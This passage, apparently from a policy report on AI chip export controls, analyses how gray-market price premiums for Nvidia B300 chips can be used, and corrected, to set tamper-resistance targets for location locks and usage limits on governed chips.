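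A designer who relies on high development costs should therefore compare them with the most that a single operation could recover while keeping its method to itself. At the April price, an operation that unlocked 10,000 chips of one generation could recover up to $210 million. If a specialist could serve many sellers, the relevant amount would be closer to what the whole market could recover.

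## When the premium gives the wrong answer

A lock that works would change the gray-market price, which the estimates so far treat as fixed. The price also depends on what else buyers can get, who will risk buying, and how long a shortage lasts. Some limits on a governed chip don't depend on where it is, so a price gap between countries is the wrong measure for them.

### Governed chips change the price

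Today's gray-market prices are for chips with no location lock. If governed chips replaced those that are easiest to divert, fewer working chips would reach China and buyers would bid up the price of the rest. Someone who could unlock a governed chip would then earn more than today's premium suggests.

How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, the number of chips sold is

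Q = k / P^ε,

where P is the price and k stands for the overall size of demand. When supply falls to a fraction s of its old level, the price becomes

new price = old price × (1/s)^(1/ε).

In April 2026 a B300 cost about $125,000 in China and $69,000 in the United States. With an elasticity of 1, halving the supply doubles the Chinese price to $250,000, and the raw premium rises from $56,000 to $181,000. The table repeats the calculation for two other elasticities. It also gives t*, the break-even tampering cost, calculated with the survival rate, discount and diversion cost assumed earlier.

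| | Price in China | Raw premium | t* | Buyers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $125,000 | $56,000 | $23,000 | – |
| Supply halves, elasticity 2 | $177,000 | $108,000 | $67,000 | Falls by 29% |
| Supply halves, elasticity 1 | $250,000 | $181,000 | $130,000 | Unchanged |
| Supply halves, elasticity 0.5 | $500,000 | $431,000 | $344,000 | Doubles |

Even with an elasticity of 2, t* nearly triples. A target based on today's premium can therefore be too low. The $500,000 price is the least plausible, because buyers would have to spend twice as much on half as many chips. It is also above the highest asking price of late 2026.

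Nobody has measured the elasticity. The Next Web (2026) attributes the price rise in spring 2026, from 4 to 7 million yuan per server, partly to tighter enforcement. If demand had stayed the same, that rise would mean that supply fell by 43% with an elasticity of 1, or by 67% with an elasticity of 2. But demand surged in the same months and nobody has published a count of the chips that arrived, so the episode supports only the claim that tighter enforcement raises prices and can't be used to estimate the elasticity.

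A lock that is too weak would partly undo its own effect on the price. Suppose tampering costs $50,000 per attempt, which looks ample beside the April t* of $23,000. After supply halves with an elasticity of 1, t* is $130,000 and attackers start unlocking chips. Leaving aside development costs, they keep adding to the supply until the price falls to

($84,000 + $50,000) / 0.855 = $157,000.

At that price, buyers purchase about 80% as many chips as before, so tampering has restored 60% of the lost supply. The lock still raises the price by a quarter, but it is much less effective than its designer expected.

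The remedy is to calculate the target at the price that would hold if nobody could break the lock. That requires estimating how much of the diverted supply governed chips would replace. The share would be small at first, because smugglers could go on diverting older chips for years. Governed chips could reduce the diverted supply even if they kept working in China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that simple location checks, which disable nothing, could deter owners from reselling their chips illegally. An early sign of this feedback would be a rising Chinese price for ungoverned chips while the US price stayed level.

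The error is in the opposite direction if Washington allows governed chips into China. If they increased the April supply by half and buyers considered them as good as ungoverned chips, the price would fall to $83,000 and the premium to $14,000, assuming an elasticity of 1.

### Substitutes and the "Whack-a-Chip" argument

A company won't pay more for a B300 than it would cost to get the same work done another way. As a rough comparison, a B300 has the raw computing speed of about eight A100s, which together cost up to $88,000 in China in June 2026. A B300 cost more than $147,000. Electricity doesn't explain the difference, since the A100s would use only about $1,300 more of it a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buyers were probably paying for the B300's larger memory and for having fewer chips to connect, house and repair, so the older chips limited its price only loosely.

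*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that efficient use of permitted chips makes hardware controls futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained the model on H20 chips, which Nvidia could then legally sell in China.

Tencent made up for the slower chips with software. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the model for each token, so it needs less computation than an ordinary model of the same size. The training code does much of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100. It also splits the model across many chips, which is easier with the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory than with the H100's usual 80.

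In this account, each time regulators lower the performance limit, Nvidia designs a chip just below it, and Chinese engineers learn to get good results from that chip. Gupta and colleagues also thought that Huawei's chips could eventually match American ones, with software as the biggest obstacle.

Buyers paid extra for banned chips, which they would have had little reason to do if permitted chips were nearly as useful. DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong even though the United States had eased its rules on the H20, and B200 servers still sold at a premium. By November 2026, sellers were asking a premium of more than four times the B300's US price. Gupta and colleagues document that Tencent itself had used A100s and H100s for other models.

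The estimate that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance also looks too generous. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* describes the H200, from the same generation as the H100, as many times more powerful than anything Nvidia was then allowed to sell in China.

The 2026 prices are an imperfect test because legal chips were scarce too. Chinese customs blocked the H200, and Downing reported in November that cards complying with the US rules were running short. A company that cannot get an H20 may pay a great deal for a B300 even if an H20 would have met its needs.

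Efficient software can also raise the premium, because it makes a B300 more productive too. If customers want the extra output, the owner can afford to pay more for the chip. This may have happened in spring 2026. Chinese models accounted for 32% of the world's token use in March, up sharply from a year earlier, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Pan and colleagues cite. B300 prices were rising at the same time.

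Chinese developers have had more success with substitutes for running models than for training them. According to ETO, DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks and runs on Chinese chips when answering users. Semafor reports that large technology companies rushed to get Huawei chips after a new model suggested how well the chips could perform. It also reports Jensen Huang's argument that China has enough green energy to make do with larger numbers of inefficient chips. Huang has a commercial interest in looser controls, but the A100 comparison suggests he is right that electricity is not the main obstacle.

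Training has suffered more. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the developer Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model after the November rule on remote access. It also reports Moonshot's warning that losing rented computing power abroad could stretch its major release cycles from six months to more than a year.

The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't fit the claim that hardware controls are futile, but it does fit the weaker claim that efficient software lets Chinese companies build good models despite the controls. A large premium is compatible with the weaker claim, because it measures how much one more advanced chip is worth to a buyer, not whether the buyer can manage without it.

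Until November, the closest substitute for a gray-market chip was one rented abroad. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, up from $4.55 a year earlier (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). At the October rate, a year of continuous use costs about $68,000. Sellers in Shenzhen were asking about $317,000 per chip that month, enough to rent one abroad for more than four and a half years. Few companies with access to rented chips would have bought at that price. The likelier buyers were speculators and companies that could not rent or needed the machines in China.

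A premium measured while buyers have substitutes is too low for a time when those substitutes are gone. Renting chips abroad is one such substitute, and it is quickly becoming unavailable. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers who refuse to supply cloud companies if any of the capacity goes to Chinese customers. Better Chinese chips, on the other hand, would make today's premium too high for later years. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, but AsiaOne reports that Chinese production can't keep up with demand.

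An analyst can account for this by recording the price and availability of the main substitutes next to every premium. For example, a target based on the April premium should come with a warning that Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad at the time.

### Buyers who are not in the market

The most eager buyers would pay more than the market price, and some potential buyers are not in the market. A government may value computing power for military or intelligence work above any price a dealer has quoted.

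State-linked organisations use the gray market. Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that the gray market was already supplying H200s to Chinese buyers. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s, enough for four servers, through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. But when a state company pays the going rate, we learn only that the chips are worth at least that much to it.

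States also have far more money than the market figures suggest. ETO lists a report that the Chinese government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan, or about $300 billion, in national AI computing infrastructure, with 80% of it sourced domestically. The illustrative $100 million attack would cost about 0.03% of that sum. Penalties are also a weak deterrent because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to sanctions.

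A market price therefore cannot set the standard for protection against a state. It is better to base that standard on the skills, equipment and time an attack would require, and to treat a target derived from the premium as protection against commercial attackers only.

Companies that fear American sanctions may value a B300 above its market price and still not buy one, so the premium reflects their demand only through what they pay to rent from less cautious owners. This could make the premium too low as a guide to tampering, depending on what else these companies fear. A company that won't hold a smuggled chip would probably not tamper with one either, but it might be more willing to tamper with a governed chip it had bought legally, especially if nobody could detect the change.

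The missing demand could be large. One of AsiaOne's sources said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. At the US price, that would buy about 65,000 B300s, almost a quarter of the number of chips smugglers are estimated to have brought into China in 2025. If companies that now stay away raised demand by half at every price, the April price would rise to $187,500 and the premium to $118,500, assuming an elasticity of 1.

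Unusually high rents and public statements that a company avoids restricted hardware are both signs of missing demand. For an important buyer, the analyst can estimate the value of the chips directly. Suppose 5,000 chips would spare an AI developer a delay that costs it $500 million. The developer could then pay up to $100,000 more per chip than it would spend on its next-best option, regardless of dealers' asking prices. The $500 million is invented, but an analyst could begin a real estimate with a company's revenue and release schedule.

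### Limits on what a chip may do

The premium is the extra amount buyers pay to have a working chip in a country where it is not supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. The premium helps estimate what someone would pay to escape the first kind of check and, to some extent, the second, because some gray-market buyers pay to stay hidden. It is of very little help in estimating what someone would pay to escape a limit on use.

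Many proposed mechanisms are limits of this kind. Ansari reviews 20 of them, including a cap that would halt a chip after a set number of operations. Another possible limit would stop a chip from joining a cluster above a certain size. An American AI laboratory could own such chips legally, and in the United States the premium is zero by definition. Taken literally, a premium of zero would mean the limit needs no protection, but the laboratory might have a strong motive to remove it.

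The value of removing a limit is the cost of living with it. Imagine a training run that needs 10,000 B300s for 90 days, with chips that refuse to work in clusters of more than 1,000. At $7.19 per chip per hour, the run costs

10,000 × 90 × 24 × $7.19 = $155 million.

If the laboratory can split the work among ten permitted clusters and this takes 30% more chip time, the limit costs it $47 million, or $4,700 per chip. That is less than a tenth of the April premium. But if the work can't be split and the finished model would bring in a profit of $2 billion, removing the limit is worth up to $200,000 per chip. The premium could therefore be far above or far below what removing the limit is worth to the laboratory, and we couldn't tell which from gray-market data.

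More efficient software can also remove the reason to tamper. A laboratory that learns to train the same model with half as many operations may fit under a cap that used to constrain it.

Tampering may not be the cheapest way around such a limit either. Ansari reports that classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against disguised workloads. If disguise works, the relevant cost is that of disguise, however strong the chip's physical protection. For limits on use, analysts should therefore set aside the premium and do a separate calculation for each limit and type of user.

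### Prices that will not last

An attacker who starts work during a price spike benefits only if prices are still high when the unlocked chips are ready to sell. Suppose development takes 18 months, and the price falls from the $375,000 that sellers asked in November 2026 towards the April level of $125,000, with the gap between them halving every six months. At the end of the project the price is

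$125,000 + $250,000 / 2^3 = $156,000,

and t* is about $50,000 instead of $237,000. If the gap takes two years to halve, the price is still $274,000 and t* is $150,000. A target based on the November quotes would be too high in both cases.

The shortage could ease. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks B300 rents, told Bloomberg that he expected rents outside China to keep falling. Data centres in five countries that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers had 90 days from 19 November to obtain US licences for advanced chips, so the outlook should be clearer by mid-February 2027.

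Other evidence suggests the shortage will last longer. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources that Stan cites, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. An attacker would have to guess which of these developments matters more.

Prices for advance orders are a better basis for a target than prices for servers in stock, because they are less sensitive to a shortage that may be over in weeks. But the discount on advance orders also covers the risk of non-delivery, so it exaggerates how far buyers expect prices to fall. Rents on contracts of a year or longer are also useful, since they exclude speculation on resale.

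An attacker who already has a working method can exploit even a short spike. If a new lock resembles one that someone has already broken, the designer should use the spike price in full.

### Why not discard the premium?

Despite its many faults, the premium is better than no number, because there is little to replace it with. A red-team test measures what an attack costs but not what anyone would pay for the result, and the budget of a hypothetical attacker is a guess. Gray-market buyers have spent real money to get around an American control on these very chips, and few other payments for evasion can be observed.

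For location locks, most errors also have a known direction. The premium is too low if governed chips will reduce the supply, if substitutes are about to disappear or if cautious buyers may enter the market. It is too high if it is based on asking prices, includes tax or comes from a brief shortage. An analyst can correct for these errors or at least state whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

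The premium is therefore better evidence that a lock is too weak than that it is strong enough. Suppose tests show that tampering with a location-locked B300 costs $5,000 per chip, including a share of the development cost. After removing value-added tax, t* was almost $11,000 at the main April price and $61,000 at the price in the September contract. The lock would look adequate only at the lowest price reported for April, which gives a t* of about $2,000. A regulator could reasonably reject the lock without knowing the elasticity of demand, because a smaller supply would only make tampering more profitable. A lock that costs $50,000 to defeat is harder to judge, because it would have been more than adequate in April but could fail once governed chips had made unlocked ones scarce.
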